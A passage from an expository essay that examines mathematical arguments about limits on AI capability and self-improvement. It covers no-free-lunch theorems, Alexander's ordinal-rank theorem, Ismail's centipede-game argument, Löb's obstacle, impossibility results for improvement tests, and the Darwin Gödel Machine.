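| soft | soft | hard | wrong | right |
| soft | hard | soft | wrong | right |
| soft | hard | hard | right | wrong |
| hard | soft | soft | right | wrong |
| hard | soft | hard | wrong | right |
| hard | hard | soft | wrong | right |
| hard | hard | hard | right | wrong |

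Each learner is right for four of the eight functions, and any other learner would be too. Exactly two functions fit any first two results, and they differ on the third, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The same counting works for any number of inputs.

But boiled eggs don't become soft again, so only four of the eight functions are possible: always soft, hard after 15 minutes, hard after 10, and hard after 5. If these are equally common, the first learner is right three times out of four and the second only once. The theorem is still true of all eight functions, but it doesn't show how well either learner does with eggs.

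As the number of inputs grows, the average becomes even less relevant to the real world, because nearly all the functions in it are about as patternless as coin tosses. Guerzhoy notes that for any particular function a program can compute, a good learner exists.

The theorems also apply to the creator. A cook who has seen the first two eggs is right exactly half the time on average over all eight functions, however much she knows about cooking. If all eight functions really were equally likely, she and her program would predict equally well.

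### The infinite choice barrier

Schlereth argues in *The Infinite Choice Barrier* that AGI is formally impossible. He defines AGI as an algorithm that does every cognitive task at least as well as people. His argument compares an algorithm's answer to each problem with the best possible answer. In *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* (2025), which he posted under the name ICBTheory, he divides the obstacles into three groups. The first comes from Gödel, Turing and Rice, the second from Shannon's information theory, and the third from Kolmogorov and Chaitin's work on complexity.

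The results he borrows are theorems, and some of them imply that every program fails on some questions. Extending this to human-level ability is interpretation. A program that misses the best possible answer falls below human level only if people find a better answer than it does, and these theorems don't show that people do.

Schlereth also claims that most real-world problems, like most records of coin tosses, have no description much shorter than themselves. Mathematicians have proved this only for coin tosses, and real problems may be very different. A few laws of motion, for example, are enough to predict eclipses centuries ahead.

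### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith made a different argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to the University at Buffalo's summary, they argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time in a single case equals the average over many cases. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a bet, devised by the physicist Ole Peters, that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. If many people each bet £100, they have £105 on average after one round. But someone who wins once and loses once has £100 × 1.5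 × 0.6 = £90. If they all keep playing, nearly all lose almost everything, while a few lucky players become so rich that the average keeps growing.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so past data don't represent the situations an agent will face later. The usual mathematical guarantees for machine learning require the training data and the later situations to come from the same distribution. If they don't, a program can do very well in training and badly afterwards.

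This much is mathematics, except for the claim about human behaviour, which is plausible. But a learner may still succeed without a guarantee. People have no such guarantee either, and Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. At least one physical system therefore has this ability, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't explain why a machine couldn't have it too.

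Landgrebe and Smith reason that a machine can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain. They argue that nobody could ever specify the equations and starting state for its roughly 10^26 interacting particles, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone did. They are probably right that nobody could, but this rules out human-level machines only if engineers have to copy the brain. Samuel wrote a program that beat him at checkers without modelling his own brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that checkers has fixed rules and everyday life doesn't. That is a real difference, but they would still have to show that copying a brain is the only way to cope with everyday life.

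Their criticism of a popular argument for the opposite view is stronger. That argument relies on the universal approximation theorem, which says that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. As they point out, the theorem doesn't establish that training on a limited amount of data will find that network, so it doesn't prove that human-level AI is achievable.

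Landgrebe and Smith also describe serious flaws in the tests that companies use to measure AI, such as programming problems whose answers had leaked into the training data. They acknowledge that bad tests don't prove machines incapable, but they predict that machines will fail continually renewed tests because they can't handle sequences absent from their training material. This is an empirical prediction, and machine-checked proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before are evidence against it.

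### Supersized machines

On 1 April 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody that claims to give at least seven arguments that machines can never be larger than humans. Cranes and cargo ships are larger than humans, so each argument must contain a mistake. The parody suggests testing arguments about intelligence by replacing "intelligence" with "size" and seeing whether the reasoning looks equally good. Guerzhoy uses the same kind of test by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet.

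Applied to Landgrebe and Smith, the test produces the argument that machines can't reach human size because human size is the product of a complex system, the growing body, that nobody can model completely. The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can build a crane without a model of human growth. A defender may reasonably reject the comparison because intelligence is harder to define and measure than size, but would then have to explain why building an intelligent machine requires a model of the brain when building a large one doesn't require a model of the body.

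## Theorems about a creator that knows its creation completely

Landgrebe and Smith argued that engineers will never know enough about the brain to build a mind. Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, assumes instead that a creator knows everything relevant about the agent it builds, and proves that under certain conditions the agent must then rank below its creator. This is as close as any published theorem comes to the ceiling claim.

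*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* contains the full proof, and Alexander (2020) gives a more readable version in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*. His agents are programs in an empty room that only list facts. An agent knows a fact if it would list it when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. He compares agents on a scale taken from the theory of ordinals, because he wanted one whose top no agent could reach.

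### Counting past infinity

Ordinals number the places in an ordered list. For a finite list, they are 0, 1, 2 and so on, but mathematicians also use them for lists that continue after infinitely many entries. Suppose a list has all the even numbers first and then all the odd ones: 0, 2, 4, ..., 1, 3, 5, .... The number 4 is in place 2. The number 1 comes after infinitely many others, and mathematicians call its place ω (omega), the first infinite ordinal. The number 3 is in place ω + 1. There is no largest ordinal, because any set of ordinals has a smallest ordinal above all its members.

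A countdown through the ordinals always ends. Someone who starts at ω, for example, has to go to a smaller ordinal next, and all of those are finite. However large a number she chooses, she has at most that many steps left. Fractions, by contrast, can go down forever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

Alexander writes ordinals as programs that print other programs. A program is a valid notation if everything it prints is a valid notation. A valid notation stands for the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs stand for. A program that stops without printing anything is valid because it has no invalid outputs.

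| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| A: stop | nothing | 0 |
| B: print A | A | 1 |
| C: print B | B | 2 |
| L: print A, then B, then C, and so on forever | a program for every finite ordinal | ω |
| M: print L | L | ω + 1 |

Under the definition, only programs built up from the bottom like this are valid. A program that prints its own text isn't valid, because the ordinal it stands for would have to be larger than itself. No program can print exactly the valid programs, because it would then be valid and would have to print its own text, which no valid program can do.

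It can be very hard to tell whether a program is valid. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and print "hello" if it finds one. "Hello" isn't a program, so the program is a valid notation for 0 if and only if the conjecture is true.

An agent's rank on this scale is the smallest ordinal above every ordinal whose notation the agent knows to be valid. If A, B and C are the only programs the agent knows to be valid, its rank is 3. If it knows this about each program in the sequence that starts with A, B and C, but not about L, its rank is ω. If it also knows that L is valid, its rank is at least ω + 1.

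### The theorem and its proof

Alexander's theorem is that if a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, then X ranks above Y. The proof takes four steps.

1. X uses Y's code to write a program P that prints every notation Y would list if told to list all the valid ones it knows.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is a valid notation.
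3. By definition, P is therefore a valid notation too, and X knows this.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal above everything Y lists, which is Y's rank. X therefore knows a notation for Y's rank, so X's own rank must be higher.

Suppose the child lists A, B, C and so on forever, and nothing else. Its rank is ω. The program P that prints this list does the same as L, so it stands for ω. The parent knows that P is valid, so the parent's rank is at least ω + 1.

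The parent only has to paste the child's code into a larger program and reason about that program. It doesn't have to run the code, which might take far too long. If the parent chooses the child at random from several designs, and knows that the child will be truthful whichever design it picks, the parent ranks above all of them. The theorem also applies to an agent that rewrites itself, with the old version as the parent and the new one as the child.

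The child can't catch up by applying the same method to itself, because it would need to know both its own code and that it is truthful. It would then rank above itself, which is impossible. The logician William Reinhardt had already proved in 1985, using a relative of Gödel's theorem, that no idealised agent of this kind can know both. A parent that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, which has the same rank, but it can't know that the copy is truthful.

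There can therefore be no endless line of agents in which each one creates the next alone and knows its code and truthfulness. Each agent would have a lower ordinal rank than its creator, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which says that no organism's descendants can reproduce forever without an occasional second parent.

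This corollary doesn't mention ranks, so it holds even if ranks have nothing to do with intelligence. But it sets no fixed limit on the number of generations. A line that starts at rank ω could have a trillion members if the first child has a high enough finite rank.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* presents these results as evidence against an intelligence explosion. It concludes that such an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", which is weaker than saying that logic rules it out.

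### Secret parts and faster children

Alexander describes a way around the theorem. Suppose two agents build a child together, each writing half of the code and keeping it secret from the other. They trust each other, so both can trust the child. Neither knows the whole code, so the proof doesn't apply to either of them, and the child may outrank both. But if a single agent created both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would rank below that grandparent.

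This exception resembles ordinary engineering, since no single person knows all the code in a large piece of software. But the company that owns the software usually has all of it, so the exception wouldn't apply if the creator were the company.

The other exception, which matters more for the ceiling claim, is speed. Alexander writes that the theorem allows a child to work much faster than its parent and do better at real-time tasks. He says that descendants may at first look more practical and better at solving problems, while their knowledge declines with each generation. If capability means performance under a time limit, a child can be more capable than its parent and still rank below it, so the theorem doesn't set a ceiling on capability.

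### What happens without each premise

The conclusion depends above all on the parent knowing that the child is truthful. Suppose X is truthful and knows its own code. X can write a program S that prints every notation X would list. Because X is truthful, S is a valid notation, and it stands for X's rank. X then builds a child that starts only from the fact that S is a valid notation and knows whatever follows from it. The child is truthful because that fact is true, and it ranks above X.

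Here X creates a child that outranks it, even though X has the child's complete code. X can't know that the child is truthful, because it would then know that S is valid and would rank above itself. This is like the case of the woman and the safe, except that X can pick out the right program without trying a thousand of them. Without the premise that X knows the child is truthful, the theorem doesn't limit what X can build, even on Alexander's own scale.

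Both agents must also be truthful, at least about the facts that the proof uses. The 2019 paper acknowledges that real agents might not be. For example, an agent might assert that 1 = 0 out of spite at being shut in a room, or pick up an error from another agent that it wrongly trusts. An agent that believes even one invalid program to be valid has no rank, because an invalid program doesn't stand for any ordinal. The theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, even if it is an excellent engineer.

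The same paper cites Gödel's 1951 remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures" in support of the seemingly obvious idea that a creator knows the code of what it creates. Gödel was discussing whether people create mathematics, and in the same lecture he allowed that people can't predict every detail of what their machines will do, because they build the machines from material they didn't create.

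A child can also learn things after its creation. Alexander answers that it will have made only finitely many observations by any given time, so one could tell the parent what they were. But the proof then compares the child only with a parent that has received everything the child learned. Suppose a mathematician correctly tells the child that a certain program is a valid notation for a very large ordinal. The child may then outrank the parent that built it. Telling the parent the same thing raises the parent's rank too, but real creators rarely receive everything their creations learn. Samuel, for example, was not given every position that his checkers program had stored.

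Alexander also assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The best move in any checkers position follows from the rules, so if that were true, Samuel and his program would both have played perfectly from the start. Logicians often assume this because it makes knowledge much easier to study, but it removes the differences in speed and skill that allowed the program to beat Samuel.

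With unlimited time, a parent could match such a child just by working through its code. The argument from ordinals proves that the parent also knows a fact the child doesn't.

### What the rank measures

Alexander argues that rank measures something important because naming larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalise. He doesn't claim that it is the one true measure of intelligence. Going from ω to ω + 1 and ω + 2 is routine. Someone who sees the pattern can write a loop that prints all of these, and that loop stands for ω·2. Similar loops give ω·3, ω·4 and so on, and a loop that writes such loops gives ω². He conjectures that each such leap requires more intelligence than the ones before it.

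This is a reasonable account of one mathematical talent, and logicians use a similar scale for the strength of formal systems. But the child that started from a single fact about S outranks its parent, although it may know hardly anything else. Alexander acknowledges that an agent could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and that some very intelligent people don't know what ordinals are. He suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures.

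### People who train a neural network

The engineers who train a neural network have its code in the sense the theorem requires, because they have all its adjustable numbers and the program that runs it. They may understand very little of how these numbers produce its answers, but the proof requires only that they have the code.

The network's engineers, however, don't know that it is truthful, and usually they know that it isn't. OpenAI, for example, warned of possible errors in its model's unchecked mathematical results. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the engineers are better than their network, and any claim that the network is better than they are needs other evidence.

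A program that reports only theorems with machine-checked proofs fits the premises much better. If its creators know that the rules of the proof language prove only true statements, they can follow Alexander's proof to specify a valid ordinal notation that the program will never prove valid. But this limit concerns ordinals, and the program may still outperform its creators on nearly every problem that mathematicians care about.

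### Knowing how the machine will play

The economist Mehmet Ismail, of King's College London, considers a person who knows a machine's strategy in a game. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that four assumptions can't all be true:

- **Superhuman machine.** The machine outperforms the human in at least one two-player game, and the human never outperforms the machine in any. In every game, the machine can also earn at least as much as people earn on average.
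- **Access to the machine's strategy.** The human can take the machine's strategy as given throughout the game, much as a chess player might consult an engine.
- **Rationality.** The human chooses the strategy that earns her the most against the machine's strategy.
- **Strategic unpredictability.** The human is free to choose a strategy other than the one the machine predicts.

In some of the games, both players can gain by cooperating. The human and the machine play each game in both roles, as chess players take turns playing white.

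The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Here is a version with six turns.

| Where the game ends | Who stops it | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | first player | 2 | 1 |
| Turn 2 | second player | 1 | 4 |
| Turn 3 | first player | 4 | 3 |
| Turn 4 | second player | 3 | 6 |
| Turn 5 | first player | 6 | 5 |
| Turn 6 | second player | 5 | 8 |
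| After turn 6 | nobody | 8 | 7 |

Suppose the machine goes second and plans to stop on turn 6. A human who knows this stops on turn 5 and gets 6 to the machine's 5. Then they swap roles, and the machine plans to stop on turn 5. The human stops on turn 4 and gets 6 to the machine's 3. She wins 12 to 8 overall because each time she stops one turn before the machine would have.

The machine could prevent this by always stopping at its first opportunity. Game theorists reach the same strategy by reasoning backwards. The second player does better by stopping on turn 6 than by continuing, so the first player should stop on turn 5, the second should therefore stop on turn 4, and so on back to turn 1. But a machine that goes first and stops immediately gets only 2. In experiments with games of this kind, people on average went at least 40 percent of the way before stopping, which would earn each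 player about 2.9 here. The gap is larger in longer games. Such a machine would earn less than people do and so wouldn't count as superhuman.

### A machine that tosses coins

The argument works if the machine follows a fixed plan, but it has a gap if the machine acts at random and the human knows only the probabilities. Suppose the machine always continues until its last turn (turn 5 if it goes first, turn 6 if it goes second) and then stops with 60 percent probability.

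When the human goes first, she can get 6 by stopping on turn 5. If she continues, she gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2 on average, so a rational player continues. The machine then gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6 on average. When the human goes second, she can get 6 by stopping on turn 4, but waiting until turn 6 again earns her 6.2 on average. The machine then averages 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6. In total, the human earns 12.4 and the machine 13.2, even though she knows its strategy and makes the best possible reply to it.

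Whether this contradicts the theorem depends on the definition of "outperform". The first version of the paper, *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), defines outperforming another player as earning more than they do with the strategies both players actually use. Under this definition, the example refutes the proof's claim that the player who makes the best reply must earn more. The claim would hold if the human could also see the results of the machine's coin tosses, because the machine would then in effect have a fixed plan each time.

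The 2023 revision requires only that a player has some strategy that would earn more than the opponent's. The human has one in this example, and she can use it without access to the machine's strategy. She beats the machine 6 to 2 by always stopping at her first opportunity. The same strategy beats any machine that sometimes continues on turn 1. Under this definition, the game rules out a superhuman machine even when the human has no access to its strategy, which contradicts Ismail's claim that any three of the four assumptions are consistent.

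It is also an odd way to win, because the human gives up more than half of what she could have earned. In a game where both players can gain, earning more than the opponent is a poor measure of how well someone plays.

### What access costs

In Ismail's first version, access means permission to read the machine's code and copy its strategy. A human chess player with this access could always make the move the machine would make in her position. She would then play as well as the machine, but only because she is using it.

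*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives the name Vinge's Principle to the claim that a lower intelligence can't accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. If this is right, reading the code of a more intelligent machine won't be enough for its creator to know what it will do, and she will have to run it. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) also allows that a machine may outperform a person who can't access or understand its strategy.

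To do better than copy the machine, the human has to find the best reply to its strategy, and Ismail's definition of rationality assumes that she does. His machine has finite computing power, but the definition sets no limit on how much computation the human can use. Suppose a chess engine always gives the same reply in the same position. If she has 30 legal moves at each turn, as Shannon estimated, and each player makes 40 moves, there are 30^40 ways for her to play, or about 10^59. Checking a billion of these a second would take about 3 × 10^42 years. Clever methods could skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that would make finding a perfect reply feasible.

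Finding one weakness can be much easier. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by playing against a fixed copy of it. The new program learned to win more than 97 percent of its games by luring KataGo into a type of blunder, although amateurs could easily beat the new program. Access to a machine's strategy can therefore help even a player who is much weaker overall to beat it. But one program's weakness doesn't show that every machine has a weakness people can feasibly find.

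Ismail recommends that governments restrict machines' access to data about human brains and behaviour, and that they give selected researchers access to work on superhuman machines. The researchers' access could help them find weaknesses like KataGo's, but it wouldn't make the machine any less capable, because it changes only what the human opponent knows.

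## Whether a creator can certify that its successor is better

According to Alexander's theorem, an agent can outrank a creator that has the agent's complete code only if the creator doesn't know that the agent is truthful. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) had already described a similar difficulty. It studies agents that approve building similar agents, which approve others in turn, like repeating tiles on a floor. An agent that demands proof before it acts has trouble approving even a copy of itself, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

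### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. One might expect T to be able to prove, for any statement P, that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb showed that T can do this only for statements it already proves:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
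2. Add the axiom "P is false" to T. The enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove P.
3. A contradiction derived from "P is false" would amount to a proof of P in T. Since the enlarged system proves that T has no such proof, it also proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So "P is false" does lead to a contradiction in T, which means that T proves P.

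For example, if P is "0 = 1", a system that proves "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" also proves that 0 = 1.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only when it has a proof in T that this is safe. It could hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's decisions in advance without doing all the successor's thinking, so it needs a general argument:

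1. The successor opens a valve only if T proves that this is safe.
2. If T proves that this is safe, it is safe.
3. Whenever the successor opens a valve, it is therefore safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. But by Löb's theorem, it can prove step 2 only for decisions that T already proves safe. So the general argument fails, even though the successor is exactly as careful as the agent.

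The argument works if the successor relies on a weaker system that T can prove sound, meaning that everything the weaker system proves is true. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so an agent that uses set theory can approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic. That successor can approve only a successor that uses a still weaker system. If an agent starts with the first of 100 systems, each of which proves that the next is sound, it can have at most 99 generations of approved descendants within that sequence.

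The agent can still build a stronger prover by copying its own code and adding the axiom "T is consistent". If T is consistent, the new program proves everything the old one does and at least one more statement, but the agent cannot prove in T that the new program is sound.

An agent that proves theorems in a theory T can write two programs that each prove more than it does, one by adding the axiom "T is consistent" and the other by adding "T is inconsistent". If T is consistent, the second axiom is false, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it doesn't lead to a contradiction. If T is sound, the first program proves only true statements and the second proves a false one, but no proof in T shows which is which. Someone who trusts T for other reasons, as mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic, knows immediately that the first program is the sound one.

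The agent can also certify some improvements. Suppose a successor uses the same axioms but finds every proof in half the steps. That is an ordinary fact about two programs, so T may well be able to prove it. The agent would then know that its successor finds proofs faster, though it still couldn't prove in general that the successor's conclusions are true.

The obstacle applies only to creators that refuse to act without a proof in one fixed system. Engineers release a new version of a program without such a proof, because it passed its tests or because they have informal reasons to trust it.

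### What the repairs give up

Besides using ever weaker systems, one can replace proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, provided it knows them only to within some margin, which can be as small as we like but not zero. They proved only that such an assignment exists, and no program can compute it.

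Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an algorithm that treats each mathematical statement like a share that pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. Before anyone has calculated the trillionth digit of π, for example, a share in "this digit is 7" should cost about ten cents. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader using a fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

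If the algorithm's current prices regularly differed from the prices it expected to set later, a trader could profit from the difference. The algorithm therefore learns to trust its later beliefs, even though it can't predict them. It also becomes increasingly confident that its axioms won't produce a contradiction in proofs up to any length it can specify, but it never becomes certain. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and it is far too slow to use.

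Demski and colleagues study agents that choose whatever they expect to turn out best. On their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance. They first show that an agent that decides at the start what it will do in every possible situation gains nothing by planning to modify itself, provided outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour. Some other plan produces the same behaviour without the modification. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee.

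Demski and colleagues' second result concerns an agent that makes each decision separately, and it assumes that these decisions fit together, which they may not. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and presses again. It earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will press red, although it would do better to rewrite itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues call the assumption that rules this out "bold and unjustifiable", and they describe their results as sketches. The results concern whether an agent wants to change itself or its successor, not whether the successor is more capable.

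### A test for improvement

A creator who gives up on general proofs can still test each candidate. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit on what such tests can guarantee. For them, a test is a program that receives the code of a current agent p and a candidate q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects q. They define two properties:

- A test is sound if every candidate it accepts is better than the current agent.
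- A test is complete if it accepts every candidate that is better than the current agent.

Moser and colleagues prove that no test is both sound and complete. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a test that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0. Whatever the test is, one can write a candidate q that does the following:

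1. Run the test on p and q.
2. If the test accepts q, output 0. If the test rejects q, output 1.

If the test accepts q, q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the test isn't sound. If the test rejects q, q scores 1 and is better than p, so the test isn't complete. The program q needs access to its own text, but a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. Von Neumann's self-copying machine relies on a similar trick.

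The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as not all programs score the same. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem and that their methods are classical.

No searcher that always halts can reliably find even one improvement in a list of candidates, although this may seem easier than judging every candidate. This holds even if the searcher can read the program that generates the list. To prove this, suppose the list consists of one program r and endless copies of p, where r outputs 0 if the searcher chooses r and 1 otherwise. If the searcher chooses r, then r is no better than p. If it doesn't, r was the only improvement on the list, and the searcher missed it.

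Adding randomness to the test doesn't help either, even if the test is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time on any pair of programs. The reason is the same as for the halting problem.

Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover a test that consults a person, since such a test isn't purely a program. But consulting a person avoids the impossibility only if no program that always halts could reproduce her judgement. If one could, she would also fail on some candidate.

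### The test and the candidate

These theorems limit how well a test can identify better candidates, not how good a candidate can be. If no candidate were ever better than the agent it replaced, a test that rejected every candidate would be both sound and complete. The theorems show that no sound and complete test exists, so some candidates must be better.

The program q in the proof is an example. If the test is sound, it must reject q, and q then outputs 1 and beats p. Anyone who knows that the test is sound can follow this reasoning and certify q as an improvement, although the test can't. The theorem about searching also doesn't support the ceiling claim, because it requires the searcher to choose from a given list. A creator who could write her own candidate would write a program that outputs 1, which has the highest possible score.

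*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves two theorems that show the same difference, which it summarises as complete capability and incomplete foresight. The first is that a program able to read and rewrite all of its own code can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. It goes through all possible texts until it reaches the target program's, then becomes that program. The second, which follows from Rice's theorem, is that no procedure can always tell whether a successor meets a given standard of performance.

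"Capability" here means only that a program can reach any other program by modifying itself. The first proof uses a rule that accepts every change, so it gives no way of finding a good program. It does show that self-modification alone doesn't limit how good a program can become. If a better program exists, the initial program can become it, though this may take impractically long.

### Tests with a time limit

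Time limits remove the impossibility. In another version of the problem, Moser and colleagues give a program a score of 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and they limit the number of candidates and the time to generate each one. A searcher can then run every candidate for T steps and choose the first that scores higher than p. Any program it chooses is an improvement, and it always finds one if one exists within those limits. The earlier proof no longer works because the awkward candidate would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

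Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on the function a program computes, whereas capability under a time limit also depends on how fast the program runs. Two programs may sort the same lists correctly, one in a second and the other in a year. They compute the same function, but only one finishes within a minute, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the property of finishing within a minute.

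Fox bases his doubts about applying Rice's theorem to machines on a separate formalism for traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. He concludes that it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait, though he doesn't claim that people know how. He adds that certainty about a machine's behaviour requires a formal proof. He calls this a tremendously high bar but thinks people may be able to meet it for some systems and traits.

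Majumdar (2026) is more pessimistic. In *The Relativity of AGI*, he argues that an agent can be general only relative to a stated range of tasks and resource limits, and that no program, including the agent itself, can certify generality with a test that is both sound and complete. He concludes that plans for self-improvement that depend on self-certification are ill-posed. But this impossibility can't hold for every range of tasks. Moser and colleagues show that an agent's average score is computable if the task has a fixed length, finitely many actions and observations, known rational probabilities and rewards, and a limit on computation at each step. For a finite set of such tasks, one can calculate the agent's scores and check whether they meet the standard.

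A timed test can still mislead. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each version scores higher than the last on the timed test but lower without the time limit. With ten tasks, the series goes as follows.

| Version | Right and fast | Right but too slow | Wrong | Timed score | Untimed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
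| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version solves one task faster but fails another that the previous version would have solved slowly. All five changes pass the timed test. None of the programs contains a copy of the test or adapts to it, so this problem differs from the one in the impossibility proof.

If late answers are worthless, as in chess with a clock, version 5 is the best of the six, but if people can wait, version 0 is the best and each later version is worse than the one before. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in this example.

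### Proof or trials

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite its own code. One part of its program works on its tasks while another searches for proofs. The axioms for these proofs describe the machine's hardware, its initial program, what is known about its environment and the rewards it should maximise. The machine makes a change only after proving that switching to the new code now has a higher expected reward than keeping the old code and continuing to search.

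The second option includes every later change that the search might find, so a change that passes is the best choice available. According to Zhang and colleagues, this guarantee requires consistent axioms and a goal that can be expressed formally. The axioms must also be true, because if they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is good. The Löbian obstacle may also arise again if the new code includes a proof searcher whose later decisions the machine has to trust.

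A test that requires proof also misses good changes. Suppose p searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one, while q always outputs 1. On the simple score that Moser and colleagues use, q is better than p if and only if the conjecture is true. A machine that requires a proof that q is better would first have to prove the conjecture. In this case, it could avoid the problem by accepting changes that are provably at least as good, since q can't score lower than p. But Moser and colleagues prove that for their score, any test that relies on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many improvements.

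A test that doesn't require proof may have to reject many safe modifications to keep out unsafe ones. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) calculates this loss for safety rather than capability. In its example, a test judges modifications by measured features on which safe and unsafe ones overlap, and it may accept only one unsafe modification in a million. The best such test accepts about 87 in every million safe ones. A test that accepts only what it can prove to be safe would accept no unsafe modifications and, assuming half of the safe ones are provable, about 500,000 in every million safe ones. In the paper's trial on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the proof-based test accepted 35 percent, and its guarantee depended on estimates of how sensitive the network was to changes.

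The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, tests new versions of an agent instead of requiring proof that they are better. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus code that lets it read and edit files. The system repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite the code around its language model, and tries the new version on programming tasks. It adds new versions that still work to the archive. It picks high-scoring agents more often, but keeps weaker ones because their descendants may turn out better.

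Its developers report that its score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Versions of the system without self-modification, or without the archive, did worse.

These figures cover only programming tasks. The language model itself never changed, so the gains came from better use of abilities it already had. The system also chose agents by their scores on the same kind of tasks that its developers used to report the gains, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain. If 80 agents all had a 20 percent chance of solving each task in a 200-task test, the luckiest would typically score about 27 percent, far short of 50. The developers also found that the improvements carried over to other language models.

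Zhang and colleagues point out that the system still depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. That dependence matters for whether the system could improve indefinitely without help, but the ceiling claim is about each step. Some of the first agent's descendants scored higher than it did, so at least one agent in the archive must have written a successor that scored higher than itself.

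## How a weak checker can verify a stronger prover

The tests in the previous section had to judge a successor from its code alone, and no program can do that for every successor without mistakes. Checking is often much easier if whoever proposes an answer, called the prover, also has to supply evidence for it. The prover may be far more capable than the checker, and the checker doesn't have to trust it.

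### Finding and checking

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes only the product. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them. Sudoku puzzles, which Wei mentions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, also take much longer to solve than to check.

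The class NP makes this idea precise. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, the limit on steps for a tractable problem. Seating guests at three tables, the earlier example, is in NP because a program can quickly check a seating plan against the list of enemies.

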